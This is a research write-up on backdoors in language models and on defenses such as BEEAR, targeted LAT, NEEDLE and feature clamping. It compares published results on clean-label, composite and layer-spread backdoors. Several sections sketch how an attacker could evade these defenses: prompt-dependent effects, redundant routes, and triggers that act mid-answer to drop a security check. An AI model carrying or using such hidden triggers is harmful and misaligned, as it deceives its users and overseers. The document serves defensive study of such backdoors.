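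$$C(R)=\max_{\|\delta\|\le R}\ \Pr_x\big[g(f(x)+\delta)\text{ shows the target behavior}\big],$$

$$A(R)=\Pr_x\big[\text{some }\delta_x\text{ with }\|\delta_x\|\le R\text{ makes }g(f(x)+\delta_x)\text{ show it}\big].$$

$C(R)$ is the share of prompts on which the best shared perturbation of size $R$ can cause bad behavior, and $A(R)$ is the share when each prompt gets its own perturbation. $A(R)$ is always at least $C(R)$. Here, a backdoor has a fixed-shift effect if $C(R)$ is close to the attack success rate when $R$ is about as large as the trigger's drift, and a prompt-dependent effect if $C(R)$ is still well below that rate.

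Whether a backdoor's effect is one fixed shift can depend on the layer. For example, a trigger might make a sentiment classifier label good reviews negative and bad reviews positive. Near the output, the trigger has to push good and bad reviews in opposite directions, so no single shift works for both. But the model might do this by setting one "give the wrong answer" switch several layers earlier. A shared perturbation at that earlier layer could set the same switch for every review.

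### A two-number example

The smallest case needs only two numbers. Let $a$ be a property of the prompt that is $+1$ for half of prompts and $-1$ for the rest, and let $u$ be a number that is 0 in normal use. The upper layers produce the harmful output when $a\cdot u$ exceeds 1. The trigger sets $u$ to $1.2a$, so the product is 1.2 for every prompt.

The trigger's drift is $+1.2$ along $u$ for half of the prompts and $-1.2$ for the other half, so the mean drift is zero and the whole effect is in the remainder from the earlier split.

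A per-prompt perturbation handles this easily. For a prompt with $a=1$, the smallest perturbation that reaches the threshold raises both numbers. If $p$ is the new value of $a$, the squared length of the perturbation is $(p-1)^2+1/p^2$, which is smallest when $p^4-p^3=1$. The solution is $p\approx1.38$, so the perturbation is about $(0.38,\,0.72)$, with norm 0.82. For prompts with $a=-1$, the smallest perturbation is the mirror image.

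A shared perturbation has to work for both kinds of prompt. Pushing $u$ up helps the prompts with $a=1$ but makes the product negative for the others, unless the perturbation also raises their $a$ above zero. The smallest perturbation that works for both is about $(1.82,\,1.22)$, with norm 2.19. It overwrites the property that the trigger's effect depends on more than it reproduces the effect itself.

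For $R$ between 0.82 and 2.19, $A(R)$ is 100% and $C(R)$ is 50%. With a norm limit of 1.5, for example, targeted LAT could reach every prompt, while a shared perturbation could reach only half of them.

BEEAR's stated objective has no norm limit, however, so the example doesn't show that BEEAR would fail. Suppose the log-odds of the harmful reply are $a\cdot u-1$ and the replies are one token long. BEEAR's inner objective then becomes

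$$1-(m+\delta_a)\,\delta_u,$$

where $m$ is the average of $a$ over the examples in the batch. The search starts from zero. If the batch contains equally many prompts of each kind, $m$ is zero, and so is the gradient, which means that the search doesn't move. But Zeng and colleagues draw 150 of their 400 examples for each search, and an exact balance would be uncommon. Any small imbalance pushes $\delta_u$ away from zero, which then pulls $\delta_a$ along with it, and the two grow together until the perturbation works on both kinds of prompt.

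It is less clear what the model would learn from this perturbation. It moves prompts with $a=-1$ to about $(0.82,\,1.22)$, close to $(1,\,1.2)$, where the trigger puts prompts with $a=1$. Nothing in that round comes near $(-1,\,-1.2)$, where the trigger puts prompts with $a=-1$, so training might repair the backdoor only for prompts with $a=1$. A later round could find the mirror-image perturbation and repair it for prompts with $a=-1$.

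So repeated rounds may catch the two kinds in turn, but this isn't guaranteed, because each round trains only against its current perturbation and nothing preserves the earlier repair. An attacker could also make the sign of the effect depend on many properties of the prompt. Ten independent yes-or-no properties would give 1,024 kinds of prompt instead of two. In a real model, a shift large enough to overwrite those properties would probably disturb much else, and training against it might have little to do with the trigger.

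Some evidence suggests that backdoors can shift the representations of different prompts in different ways. *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers* (2026) measured how far poisoning had shifted prompt representations in the text encoder of an image generator. Control prompts stayed in a compact group, while prompts related to the attacker's target style, such as "black and white", moved further and spread into several clusters. The spread still followed a small number of directions. These measurements come from a different kind of model, and they don't test whether a shared perturbation would remove the backdoor.

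### Clean-label backdoors

The most direct evidence that ordinary backdoors can defeat BEEAR comes from an August 2026 comparison of two ways to poison data. Suppose an attacker wants a trigger to make a model call any film review positive. In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger to negative reviews and changes their labels to positive. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger to positive reviews and leaves their labels unchanged, so someone checking the data finds nothing mislabeled.

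Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, planted backdoors of both kinds in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They used three datasets: news articles to sort by topic, film reviews to sort by sentiment, and harmful requests from the targeted LAT project. The trigger was a rare token, a phrase or a style of sentence. Combining the models, datasets and triggers with the two kinds of poisoning gives 54 settings.

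On Llama-3.1-8B, BEEAR lowered the average dirty-label attack success rate to 17.3%, but the average clean-label rate stayed around 90%, and in one setting the rate rose slightly after the defense. Results were similar on the other two models, with dirty-label averages of 13.9% and 10.6% and clean-label averages of roughly 85% to 88%.

A defense called RepGuard had the opposite results. It reduced the clean-label rate on Llama to 30.6% and left the dirty-label rate at 91.7%. This makes it unlikely that the clean-label backdoors were simply stronger, and the two kinds of backdoor seem to differ in some other way.

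However, the paper gives identical undefended rates for all three models in its comparison of defenses, and some of these differ from the rates it gives elsewhere. For clean-label poisoning on Llama with a rare token and harmful requests, the undefended rate is 74.3% in one place and 62.5% in another. The rate after BEEAR is 68.9%, so BEEAR either lowered the rate slightly or raised it, depending on which undefended figure is correct. Most of the undefended rates are above 90% in both places, so the overall contrast doesn't depend on this reporting flaw.

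To explain the contrast, Zeng, Niu and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which express a hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. For every setting, they ran a clean and a poisoned model on inputs with and without the trigger, giving four conditions. They picked about 60 features whose changes most strongly pushed the output toward or away from the attacker's label, and sorted them by the conditions in which they were active.

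| Feature type | Where it is active | Share in dirty-label backdoors | Share in clean-label backdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Mainly in the poisoned model when the trigger is present | 47.0% | 20.8% |
| Suppressed | Everywhere except there | 25.5% | 20.9% |
| Mixed | None of the other three patterns | 19.3% | 45.9% |
| Weight-modified | In the poisoned model, with or without the trigger | 8.3% | 12.3% |

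Interaction features were the largest group in all 27 dirty-label settings, and mixed features in all 27 clean-label settings. Zeng, Niu and colleagues argue that BEEAR looks for a separable component that the trigger switches on. Dirty-label backdoors have such a component, while clean-label backdoors work through features that the model also uses for normal tasks.

### Do the feature types explain the failure?

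This explanation is plausible, but the counts are only correlated with BEEAR's results. Nobody varied the mix of features while keeping the kind of poisoning the same. Attackers use clean-label poisoning to get past people who inspect the training data, and any resistance to latent perturbation is a side effect.

The categories are fairly loose. A feature counts as "mixed" when it fails the other three tests, and as an interaction feature only if its activation more than doubles. The paper's example of a mixed feature has an activation of 26 to 29 in three of the conditions and 52.9 when the poisoned model is given the trigger. With a threshold of 1.5 instead of 2, it would count as an interaction feature.

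Zeng, Niu and colleagues varied these settings, and dirty-label backdoors always had the larger share of interaction features. The size of the gap is much less stable. On Gemma, the dirty-label share rises from 38.5% to 49.1% and then falls to 37.6% as one cutoff increases, although under the published rule a higher cutoff can only lower the share. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight.

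A larger problem is that the types are based on activations averaged over many prompts, so they can't show whether the trigger changes the activations in the same way on every prompt. A mixed feature might rise by the same amount on every prompt, even though the model also uses it for something else. A single shared vector would then reproduce the change.

Another possible explanation is that BEEAR was searching for the wrong behavior. The original tests used "Sure" or samples of unsafe code, but neither makes sense for sorting news by topic. A defender would have to decide which wrong label to search for, and Zeng, Niu and colleagues don't say how they chose. The target label also matters in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025), a related defense for classifiers. It first has to obtain a shift specific to the class the attacker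 has poisoned, then trains the model to keep every example in its correct class under that same shift.

If the researchers used the same examples of bad behavior for both kinds of poisoning, a poor choice of examples can't be the full explanation, since BEEAR worked on the dirty-label backdoors. The results on harmful requests also suggest this, because "Sure" would have been a natural choice for that dataset, and the clean-label rates on Llama still ended between 68.9% and 93.4%.

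BEEAR's repair step could also fail even if its search finds the right perturbation. In clean-label poisoning, every training example with the trigger belongs to the target class, so the model may learn to treat the trigger as one more sign of that class. A negative review with the trigger might then reach the upper layers with hidden states much like those of a positive review, and the upper layers can't separate inputs whose hidden states coincide.

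That is close to the entanglement that Zeng, Niu and colleagues describe, but it does not depend on whether a fixed shift exists. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports a similar effect in backdoors that make models answer harmful questions, where the trigger made the hidden states of harmful questions resemble those of harmless ones. But BEEAR has removed backdoors with that kind of target, so the resemblance alone would cause a failure only if it were very close.

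Testing targeted LAT on the same models would help separate these explanations, but it wasn't among the four defenses compared. Because targeted LAT computes a perturbation for each prompt, it should do much better than BEEAR if each prompt needs its own shift, but it should struggle too if the triggered states are nearly the same as ordinary ones.

### Clamping features instead of retraining

Zeng, Niu and colleagues propose a different defense, which leaves the weights unchanged and corrects the hidden states while the model runs. For each feature, it compares the average activation on the inputs to be protected with the average on a small clean set, then picks the features whose averages differ most. It replaces their values with those from a reference model, either the public base model or a clean fine-tuned one.

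Clamping worked on both dirty-label and clean-label backdoors. With the base model as the reference, the attack success rate on Llama, averaged over the three triggers, was at most 8.1% on any dataset for dirty-label backdoors and 9.6% for clean-label ones. The highest single rate on any model was 28.2%. With a clean fine-tuned model as the reference, the rate was at most 15.4% in every setting. Clamping to the base model lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs by up to about four percentage points.

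These results show that a limited set of features at one layer carries most of the effect in both kinds of backdoor, but not that the effect is a fixed shift. Clamping overwrites a feature's value however far the trigger moved it, so it would work just as well if the shift had a different size or sign on every prompt. In the two-number example, clamping $u$ to zero would remove the backdoor completely.

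Clamping relies on more help than BEEAR does. It requires a clean model fine-tuned for the task, which a defender could simply use instead. Its choice of features also depends on having enough triggered inputs in the set to be protected. If only one input in a thousand contains the trigger, the trigger's effect on the average shrinks a thousandfold, and the method may pick the wrong features. The published figures are the lowest attack success rates the researchers found with little loss of accuracy, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tune clamping to minimize that rate.

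### Evidence that most effects are simple

Other recent work suggests that backdoors usually do have a simple effect. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (June 2026), Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues compared seven backdoors with quite different target behaviors. For three backdoors, they ran clean and backdoored versions of Qwen3-8B on the same triggered prompts and listed the ten sparse-autoencoder features that differed most between the two versions. Five features appeared on at least two of the three lists.

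They then added or subtracted each feature's direction $d_i$ in the residual stream:

$$h'=h+\alpha\,d_i.$$

This is a fixed shift, the same for every prompt. Subtracting it from triggered prompts tests whether the backdoor needs the feature. Adding it to clean prompts tests whether the shift alone can produce the target behavior, which BEEAR relies on. The researchers repeated both tests with a mean direction, the average difference between triggered and clean prompts for one of the backdoors. The table shows how far each shift reduced the attack success rate and how often it induced the target behavior on clean prompts. For the single features, it gives the best of the five results.

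| Backdoor | Reduction, best feature | Induced, best feature | Reduction, mean direction | Induced, mean direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers harmful requests | 98% | 72% | 79.8% | 89.9% |
| Prints "WE ARE WATCHING YOU" | 100% | 98% | 62.0% | 99.0% |
| Refuses harmless requests | 100% | 39% | 77.0% | 26.0% |
| Gives unsafe advice for one country | 81% | 78% | 39.4% | 67.7% |
| Wrong sentiment, planted by fine-tuning | 96% | 91% | 0.0% | 61.0% |
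| Wrong sentiment, planted by editing weights | 42% | 30% | 1.9% | 20.0% |

The seventh backdoor works in reverse, because its trigger is a password that makes the model helpful again. Adding two of the features unlocked the model on all clean prompts, and subtracting any of them had no effect.

One fixed vector therefore substantially weakens most of these backdoors. The mean direction barely weakened the two sentiment backdoors, but it came from a different backdoor, so this result shows only that they don't share that particular shift. They may still have fixed shifts of their own. A single feature reduced the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor's attack success rate by 96%, so that backdoor does seem to have a simple effect.

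The weight-edited backdoor is a better candidate for an effect that is not one fixed shift, since even the best feature reduced it by only 42%. The induction figures on sentiment are also weak evidence either way, because a direction from a general test for misaligned behavior, unrelated to any trigger, produced the attacker's label on every clean prompt for both backdoors. With only two possible labels, many kinds of interference can produce that result.

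Mahmoud and colleagues also found a backdoor on which the five features had little effect. They trained a model to associate the year 2027 with content about Israel, and the association spread to unrelated questions, such as which intelligence agency is best. Two other features, both specific to Hebrew text and Israel, controlled it consistently. This backdoor didn't share its structure with other backdoors, but the structure still seems to have been simple. BEEAR only requires the prompts that activate the same backdoor to have something in common, not different backdoors.

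Blocking the five directions during fine-tuning stopped many backdoors from forming. On Qwen3-8B, the attack success rate of the backdoor for harmful requests was 3% with the directions blocked and 95% without. Fine-tuning apparently didn't encode most of the behaviors another way, at least in one pass over the data. There were exceptions, such as the country-specific advice in Gemma-3-4B, where blocking the directions lowered the rate only from 32% to 29%.

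*Backdoor Collapse* (2025) adds indirect support. Its method uses known backdoors to remove unknown ones, and it left average attack success rates of 3% to 6% in three models, with triggers ranging from a word to a paragraph. That result would be surprising if each backdoor worked in its own way. The pruning study mentioned above found that other trigger words could also activate a backdoor, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered.

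The strongest evidence comes from NEEDLE, the October 2026 method in which Kim and colleagues delete a backdoor's mean direction from the weights. The defender has to know the trigger already, so NEEDLE isn't an alternative to BEEAR, but it is a good test of how simple a backdoor's effect is. If $b$ is the unit vector along that direction at some layer, estimated from 100 pairs of prompts, the simplest form of the edit replaces each matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream with

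$$W'=W-b\,b^{\top}W.$$

Since $b^{\top}W'=0$, the edited matrix can't write along $b$. The full method adjusts the edit to leave four refusal-related directions unchanged, and it uses no gradient training.

NEEDLE reduced the average attack success rate across six backdoors from 99.5% to 1.7% in Gemma-3-4B and from 99.1% to 5.0% in Qwen3-4B. It also reduced the rate to between 0.5% and 5% for one backdoor in a 12-billion-parameter model and for two backdoors trained by full fine-tuning instead of with a small adapter. NEEDLE was least effective when the backdoor made the model refuse harmless requests, where up to 15.5% of attacks still succeeded. In that case, the backdoor's direction lies largely within the refusal directions that NEEDLE protects.

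One of the backdoors had a complicated activation condition but a simple effect. It inserted a secret key into the model's answer only if the prompt contained the trigger and asked for code. Training included coding requests without the trigger and non-coding requests with it, so neither condition was enough on its own. NEEDLE reduced the backdoor's success rate to 0% for each of the two triggers in both models.

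NEEDLE deletes a separate direction at each of 23 layers, so "one direction" is a slight simplification. The result also depends on where the defender measures the direction. In Gemma, after the simple form of the edit, the backdoor's success rate was the 5.5% mentioned earlier when the direction came from the whole response, but 100% when it came from the last token of the prompt. In Qwen, the rates were 2.5% and 9%, respectively. The common shift in these models evidently shows up more clearly while the model is writing its answer than just before it starts.

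Deletion also covers more cases than a fixed shift does, because it removes a whole line and so works for shifts of any size in either direction along it. But NEEDLE finds the line by averaging, and in the two-number example the average drift is zero, so it would find nothing. Fu and Gao's method looks for the main direction of variation around the average, so it would find $u$. A prompt-dependent effect that varies along a single line is therefore hard for BEEAR but easy for someone who knows the trigger and looks at the variation. To evade that search as well, the attacker would have to spread the effect over many directions.

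NEEDLE may have succeeded in large part because each backdoor it was tested on had one fixed output, either an insult, a stock refusal or a particular key. When Kim and colleagues translated the deleted directions into words, they got "stupid" and "idiot" for the insult and "KEY" and "SECRET" for the key. Since the output was the same for every prompt, it isn't surprising that much of the shift was too. Backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests have no fixed output, but they can still work through a single switch that turns refusal off. The least tested cases are behaviors with neither a common output nor an obvious switch, such as mistakes that depend on the details of each question.

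## Backdoors spread over layers, positions or turns

A backdoor can be "distributed" in two senses. The attacker can split the trigger across different parts of the prompt or different turns of a conversation, or the computation leading from the trigger to the bad behavior can run through many layers and attention heads instead of a few. A backdoor can be distributed in one sense but not the other, since a single attention head could detect two words at opposite ends of a prompt, and one rare word could cause small changes in every layer.

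BEEAR and targeted LAT search hidden states without looking for the trigger. A scattered trigger should therefore weaken these defenses only if its effect on the hidden states is also hard to reproduce.

### Triggers in several pieces

Composite backdoor attacks (CBA) put several trigger words in different parts of the prompt, and the backdoor fires only when all of them are present. *Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested a version with the words "instantly" and "frankly". When both appear, the model labels any text "joy" in one task and "positive" in another. Neither word is supposed to do anything alone, so a user who happens to write "frankly" shouldn't expose the backdoor.

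DTBA, an attack on chat models, spreads its trigger over the turns of a conversation, using topics instead of fixed words. A user might mention a bank in one turn and a robbery in another, and the combination makes the model give harmful answers. A filter that checks each message separately could miss the combination.

In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trigger is the length of the input, so no word carries it. Estimates of each token's contribution to the output showed that most of it came from the trigger word "cf" in an ordinary backdoor, whereas with the length trigger it came from the tokens around and after the point where the input crossed the threshold. These estimates are only correlational, but they fit a trigger that has no single location.

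Chen and colleagues compared eight existing defenses, including BEEAR, on CBA, DTBA and several other attacks. One of the other attacks, layerwise weight poisoning (LWP), also needs a combination of tokens and puts the backdoor in the model's early layers, where later fine-tuning changes it less. The table shows attack success rates before and after BEEAR. Emotion and SST-2 are text-classification tasks, and the DeepSeek-R1 model is a small, seven-billion-parameter version.

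| Model | CBA, Emotion | CBA, SST-2 | LWP, Emotion | LWP, SST-2 | DTBA, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 74.9% → 48.4% | 100% → 28.6% | 62.3% → 4.6% | 56.7% → 43.0% | 65.0% → 13.0% |
| GPT-J | 98.9% → 57.3% | 100% → 13.6% | 81.3% → 10.7% | 65.2% → 1.4% | 71.0% → 6.0% |
| Llama | 99.7% → 25.4% | 74.0% → 53.8% | 73.4% → 2.7% | 69.2% → 4.4% | 54.0% → 13.5% |
| Llama-2 | 100% → 83.4% | 100% → 35.6% | 76.1% → 6.3% | 73.8% → 2.1% | 38.0% → 8.5% |
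| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% → 14.1% | 100% → 15.8% | 75.3% → 7.0% | 71.5% → 9.7% | 75.0% → 26.0% |

BEEAR clearly failed against CBA, leaving it with an average success rate of about 38%. CBA's need for several pieces can't fully explain this, because LWP also needs several, and BEEAR reduced its success rate to 10.7% or less in nine of ten cases. BEEAR also did fairly well against DTBA, although DTBA's pieces are further apart than CBA's.

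CBA also resisted methods that don't involve hidden states. Fine-tuning on clean data left it at 100% on both Llama-2 tasks but cut LWP to 0.3% and 3.4%. CBA therefore seems hard to remove in general. It was mostly stronger than LWP to begin with, and its trigger words are common English adverbs, which the model can't just learn to ignore. Nobody has separated these explanations. A cleaner test would train two models with the same two trigger words, one where either word activates the backdoor and one where both are necessary, and then run BEEAR on each.

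Chen and colleagues' method did much better on CBA, reducing the attack's success rate to between 1.1% and 8.9%. It fine-tunes a clean model on a small amount of trusted data, merges its weights with those of the suspect model, and adds dictionary definitions of keywords to each prompt. Most of the benefit comes from merging. On Llama-2 and the Emotion task, merging alone reduced the success rate to 12.9%, while the definitions alone left it at 98.2%. However, merging requires a trusted copy of the original model, which BEEAR's defender doesn't have.

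### How several pieces can produce one shift

Suppose a trigger has two pieces, and attention copies a vector for each of them to the last position of the prompt. Let $t_1$ and $t_2$ be 1 when the corresponding piece is present and 0 when it is absent. The hidden state at that position is then

$$h(x)=h_0(x)+t_1v_1+t_2v_2,$$

where $h_0(x)$ is the state without either piece. Suppose also that the later layers produce the target behavior when the added part, measured along some direction $w$, exceeds a threshold $c$:

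$$w\cdot v_1<c,\qquad w\cdot v_2<c,\qquad w\cdot(v_1+v_2)>c.$$

The backdoor needs both pieces, but when both are present, the drift is $v_1+v_2$ for every prompt, which a shared perturbation can reproduce exactly. Requiring several pieces makes the trigger harder to recognize without making its effect more complicated. The key-inserting backdoor that Kim and colleagues removed is similar, since it needed both a trigger and a request for code.

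The architecture encourages this kind of combination. In the language models discussed here, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so a signal that all the pieces are present can arise only at or after the last piece. That signal has to reach the last position of the prompt to affect the next token, but it doesn't have to get there by layer 9, the layer BEEAR usually perturbs.

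Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced this process in Gaperon-8B, an English-French model given a harmless backdoor during pre-training. A trigger of three Latin words (nine tokens) makes the model continue English text in French. They replaced the trigger's embeddings with noise, then restored the original activations one component at a time to see which brought back the French output.

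Attention heads in roughly layers 3 to 7 of 32 gather the trigger's signal into the last position. No head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten most important together account for only 20% to 25%, so this step is spread over many heads. After that, the signal runs through that position alone. Corrupting that position at any layer removed the trigger's effect completely but also damaged the model's other abilities.

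The order of the three words made little difference, except when it was fully reversed. Four of the five other orders worked at least 96% of the time, and the full reversal worked 69.8% of the time. This is roughly what one would expect if each word adds its own vector, because the sum doesn't depend on the order. But the three words were adjacent at the end of the prompt, so the result is weaker evidence about pieces several turns apart.

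*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, tested whether one shift is enough. They used sparse autoencoders to find features that respond to the trigger, then added single feature directions to ordinary English prompts. In the best run at layer 15, one direction made 95% of the prompts continue in French. For a second trigger, which switches the output to German, the same approach reached only 7%, even though the features detected that trigger about as well. Antoun and colleagues suggest that the model has seen too little German, which makes up less than 1% of its training data. The French result might also be partly due to how easily this model switches to French.

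BEEAR's original tests included one trigger with widely separated text, a 60-token paragraph at both the start and the end of the prompt. Zeng and colleagues reduced its attack success rate from 82.5% to 0%. But the model may have needed only one of the two parts, so the trigger isn't necessarily composite.

### How widely backdoor mechanisms spread

Studies that locate backdoors inside the network reach different conclusions about how many components matter, partly because they examine different backdoors and measure importance in different ways.

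In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) planted three kinds of backdoor in Llama-2-7B-chat and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct by fine-tuning. One changed the label of news articles, one produced stock refusals and one made the model answer harmful requests. To see which attention heads promoted the backdoor, they averaged each head's output over triggered prompts and substituted that average into runs on clean prompts. Disabling about 3% of the heads, or about 30 of the 1,024 in Llama-2-7B, cut the attack success rate by around 90%.

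They then combined the outputs of these heads into one vector. Adding it to a single hidden state raised the attack success rate on clean inputs to nearly 100%, and subtracting it from triggered inputs lowered the rate to as little as 0.39%. So one fixed vector can reproduce the effect of a mechanism that uses heads in several layers, which favors BEEAR. A LessWrong post, *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, reproduced these results but criticizes the measure. If an attack succeeds only when the model gives an exact refusal, a model that starts refusing in slightly different words is counted as free of the backdoor. This weakens the claim that subtracting the vector removes the backdoor more than the claim that adding it activates the backdoor.

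Fine-tuned backdoors can depend heavily on even fewer heads. In *Backdoor Collapse*, disabling one head at a time in the most important layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reduced attack success by 38% to 60%, depending on the trigger. An earlier paper, *Analyzing and Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, attributed backdoors mainly to the feed-forward networks in early layers, together with the input embeddings. None of these mechanisms seems to be spread evenly across the network.

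The Gaperon backdoors use more heads, but many of those heads already help determine the language of ordinary text. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) compared the ten heads most responsible for the trigger's effect with the ten most responsible for the choice of language in ordinary text. The Jaccard index, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either, ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across three model sizes, so the two lists shared three to six heads. The index expected by chance is below 0.01.

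This reuse lets a defense reach the behavior through components the model already has, but suppressing them may damage normal use, as with the mixed features in clean-label backdoors. It is less clear how much the trigger depends on the shared heads. Disabling them made German continuations much less likely, both with the trigger and in ordinary German text, but had no significant effect on French in the two larger models.

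Some backdoors spread across many layers without anyone planning it. A July 2026 experiment with a 350-million-parameter code model compared triggers in code comments with structural triggers, such as renamed variables or dead code. With 5% of the training data poisoned, the comment triggers worked about 91% of the time and the structural ones about 31%. Disabling the feed-forward network in any of 19 of the model's 20 layers noticeably weakened the renamed-variable backdoor. Yet restoring five of the 80 trained parts of the adapter removed all the structural backdoors, while removing the comment backdoors required restoring ten.

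Spreading didn't make these backdoors robust, but the comparison isn't clear-cut. Three of the five structural backdoors depended on only eight to ten layers, fewer than the 11 to 13 for the comment backdoors. A backdoor may also be easy to remove simply because it is weak. The attacker hadn't tried to make any of them redundant, and redundancy is what would matter most against a defense that repairs only one route.

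### Editing one layer or several

The results in *Lethe* allow a more direct comparison between backdoors planted in one layer and in several. Two of its attacks plant the backdoor with methods for editing facts in a model's weights. ROME changed one layer each of GPT2-XL and GPT-J, while MEMIT changed five neighboring layers of GPT2-XL and six of GPT-J. Both attacks used the rare token "tq" as the trigger.

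| Model and task | One layer edited (ROME) | Several layers edited (MEMIT) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, Emotion | 73.3% → 3.0% | 71.1% → 3.7% |
| GPT2-XL, SST-2 | 99.5% → 17.8% | 100% → 19.6% |
| GPT-J, Emotion | 69.9% → 5.1% | 78.6% → 7.3% |
| GPT-J, SST-2 | 100% → 4.2% | 99.1% → 6.5% |

The rate after BEEAR was higher for the multi-layer edit in all four cases, but only by 0.7 to 2.3 percentage points. In GPT2-XL, BEEAR perturbed layer 16 even though the ROME edit was in layer 17. This can work because the perturbed state passes through layer 17 on its way to the output.

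LWP is also relevant because it trains the backdoor into the early layers one by one, and BEEAR mostly removed it. Neither attack fully tests a spread mechanism, because the edited layers are adjacent or near the bottom of the network and the attackers chose them for other reasons. Chen and colleagues also didn't test targeted LAT. We have to rely mostly on argument to predict what would happen if an attacker spread a backdoor across the whole network to defeat either defense.

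### Why a spread mechanism can need a larger perturbation

By the cut argument, latent perturbations can still reach a mechanism's effect on the next token when the mechanism is spread over many layers. But spreading it can change where the defense has to perturb the hidden states, and by how much.

Suppose the model misbehaves when a signal at the last position reaches $c$. With the trigger present, each layer $k$ adds $s_k$ to the signal by reading from the trigger's own positions, and the total over all $L$ layers is just enough. After layer $\ell$, the last position carries

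$$S_\ell=\sum_{k=1}^{\ell}s_k,\qquad S_L=c.$$

The remaining layers would supply the rest only if the trigger were present in the input. A perturbation confined to the last position therefore has to supply all of $c$, so it must be $c/S_\ell$ times as large as the trigger's drift there. If all 32 layers contribute equally and the perturbation is at layer 9, the ratio is $32/9$, or about 3.6. If layers 3 to 7 make the entire contribution, as they roughly do in Gaperon-8B, the ratio at layer 9 is 1.

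BEEAR can produce the larger perturbation because its formula has no size limit. Targeted LAT does have a limit, but it perturbs every position in the prompt, so it can also reproduce the drift at the trigger's own positions. The later layers then add to that drift as they normally would. Targeted LAT can also split the perturbation across its four layers. Spreading a backdoor in this simple way shouldn't defeat either search alone.

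Repair is a bigger concern because BEEAR may train the model to withstand a large shift at the last five positions without changing the later heads that read the trigger at other positions. If every route ends in the same final step, blocking that step would still disable the backdoor. But an attacker could build two complete routes with separate final steps, one that reaches the last positions before layer 9 and another that reads the trigger's positions only in later layers. Training against the first route might not affect the second. As in the two-number example, a later round of BEEAR might catch what the first one missed, but is not guaranteed to.

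### Which layers and positions to perturb

The best layer to perturb seems to be one where the trigger's signal has reached the perturbed positions but enough layers remain to act on it. That would fit BEEAR's results, which were best overall at layers 9 to 12, although the best layers differed somewhat among the eight models Zeng and colleagues tested.

The circuit studies suggest why BEEAR works best in a particular range of layers. Lasnier and colleagues found that the trigger's representation in the Gaperon models forms between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the network. In a 32-layer model, 25% is layer 8, just before BEEAR's best range. The feature-steering results also depended strongly on depth. One direction switched up to 95% of prompts to French at layer 15, but the best result at layer 26 was 28%. These results come from different models and backdoors, so the close match with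 BEEAR's range may be partly a coincidence.

A composite trigger could change which layer is best to perturb. If the model combines topics from several turns only halfway through the network, the last five positions at layer 9 might represent the separate topics but not their combination. Adding the missing signal at layer 9 could still work, but there might be no direction there that later layers already treat as "all pieces present". The search would then have to find another way to cause the behavior, which might not resemble the trigger.

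Targeted LAT perturbs layers 4, 12, 20 and 28, so it depends less on guessing the right layer and can act both before and after such a combination. But this also gives the adversary many more ways to cause bad behavior without resembling the trigger. BEEAR restricts the search more by perturbing only a small set of positions, which probably helps when the restriction fits the backdoor and hurts when it doesn't. A defender could run BEEAR at several layers in turn, but its published tests treat each layer separately, so they don't show whether a later run would preserve an earlier repair.

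### Tokens that the model writes itself

The cut argument covers only the first token of the answer. Later tokens pass through the early layers themselves and can use attention there to read the original prompt, and no choice of prompt perturbation fully removes this exception.

Let $T$ be the last position of the prompt and $h_j^{(m)}$ the hidden state at position $j$ after layer $m$. For an answer token at position $i>T$, the state after layer $\ell$ depends on the answer text up to that token and on the prompt's states in the layers below:

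$$h_i^{(\ell)}=\Phi_\ell\big(\{h_j^{(m)}:j\le T,\ m<\ell\},\ \text{answer so far}\big).$$

A trigger in the prompt can leave traces in all of these lower states, but perturbing only the prompt at layer $\ell$ leaves none, because the perturbation comes after them. The answer token's state at layer $\ell$ therefore lacks whatever its early attention heads would have picked up from the trigger. From the next layer on, the answer token can attend to the perturbed prompt, but that may not have the same effect.

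A backdoor could exploit this by behaving normally at first. For example, a coding assistant might write a correct function header, then use an early attention head to detect the trigger and leave out a security check. The trigger would have no effect on the first token, so a perturbation that imitated its effect there would not reproduce the backdoored behavior. The search could still find a perturbation that makes the model write insecure code in some other way, but the guarantee from the cut would no longer apply.

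BEEAR is especially vulnerable to backdoors spread over token positions when its example of bad behavior is the single token "Sure", because its search then covers only the first token of the answer. That may be enough for backdoors that turn off refusal, where the opening words largely determine what follows. The sleeper-agent test is more reassuring because the search used whole samples of unsafe code and the unsafe outputs disappeared. It is unknown whether the backdoored model used the year again while writing the code.

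Kim and colleagues found that deleting the backdoor direction in Gemma worked only when they had measured it over the response instead of at the last prompt token, which suggests that the answer positions can matter. This doesn't prove that answer tokens attend to the trigger again, because the signal could have reached them through later layers or through the words the model had already written. The Gaperon circuit studies don't show whether they do, because Kulumba and colleagues, and Lasnier and colleagues in their patching experiments, measured only the first token after the trigger.

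Targeted LAT starts perturbing at layer 4, so answer tokens can attend to unperturbed prompt states only in the first few layers, compared with the first nine in BEEAR. If answer tokens gather information about a trigger mainly in layers 3 to 7, much of this would happen after LAT's first perturbation but before BEEAR's. Perturbing the answer positions during training would address the problem more directly. This would be easy to implement because the defender already has example answers to train on, but it would also give the adversary a more direct way to force bad text without imitating any trigger.

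## Several triggers with different targets

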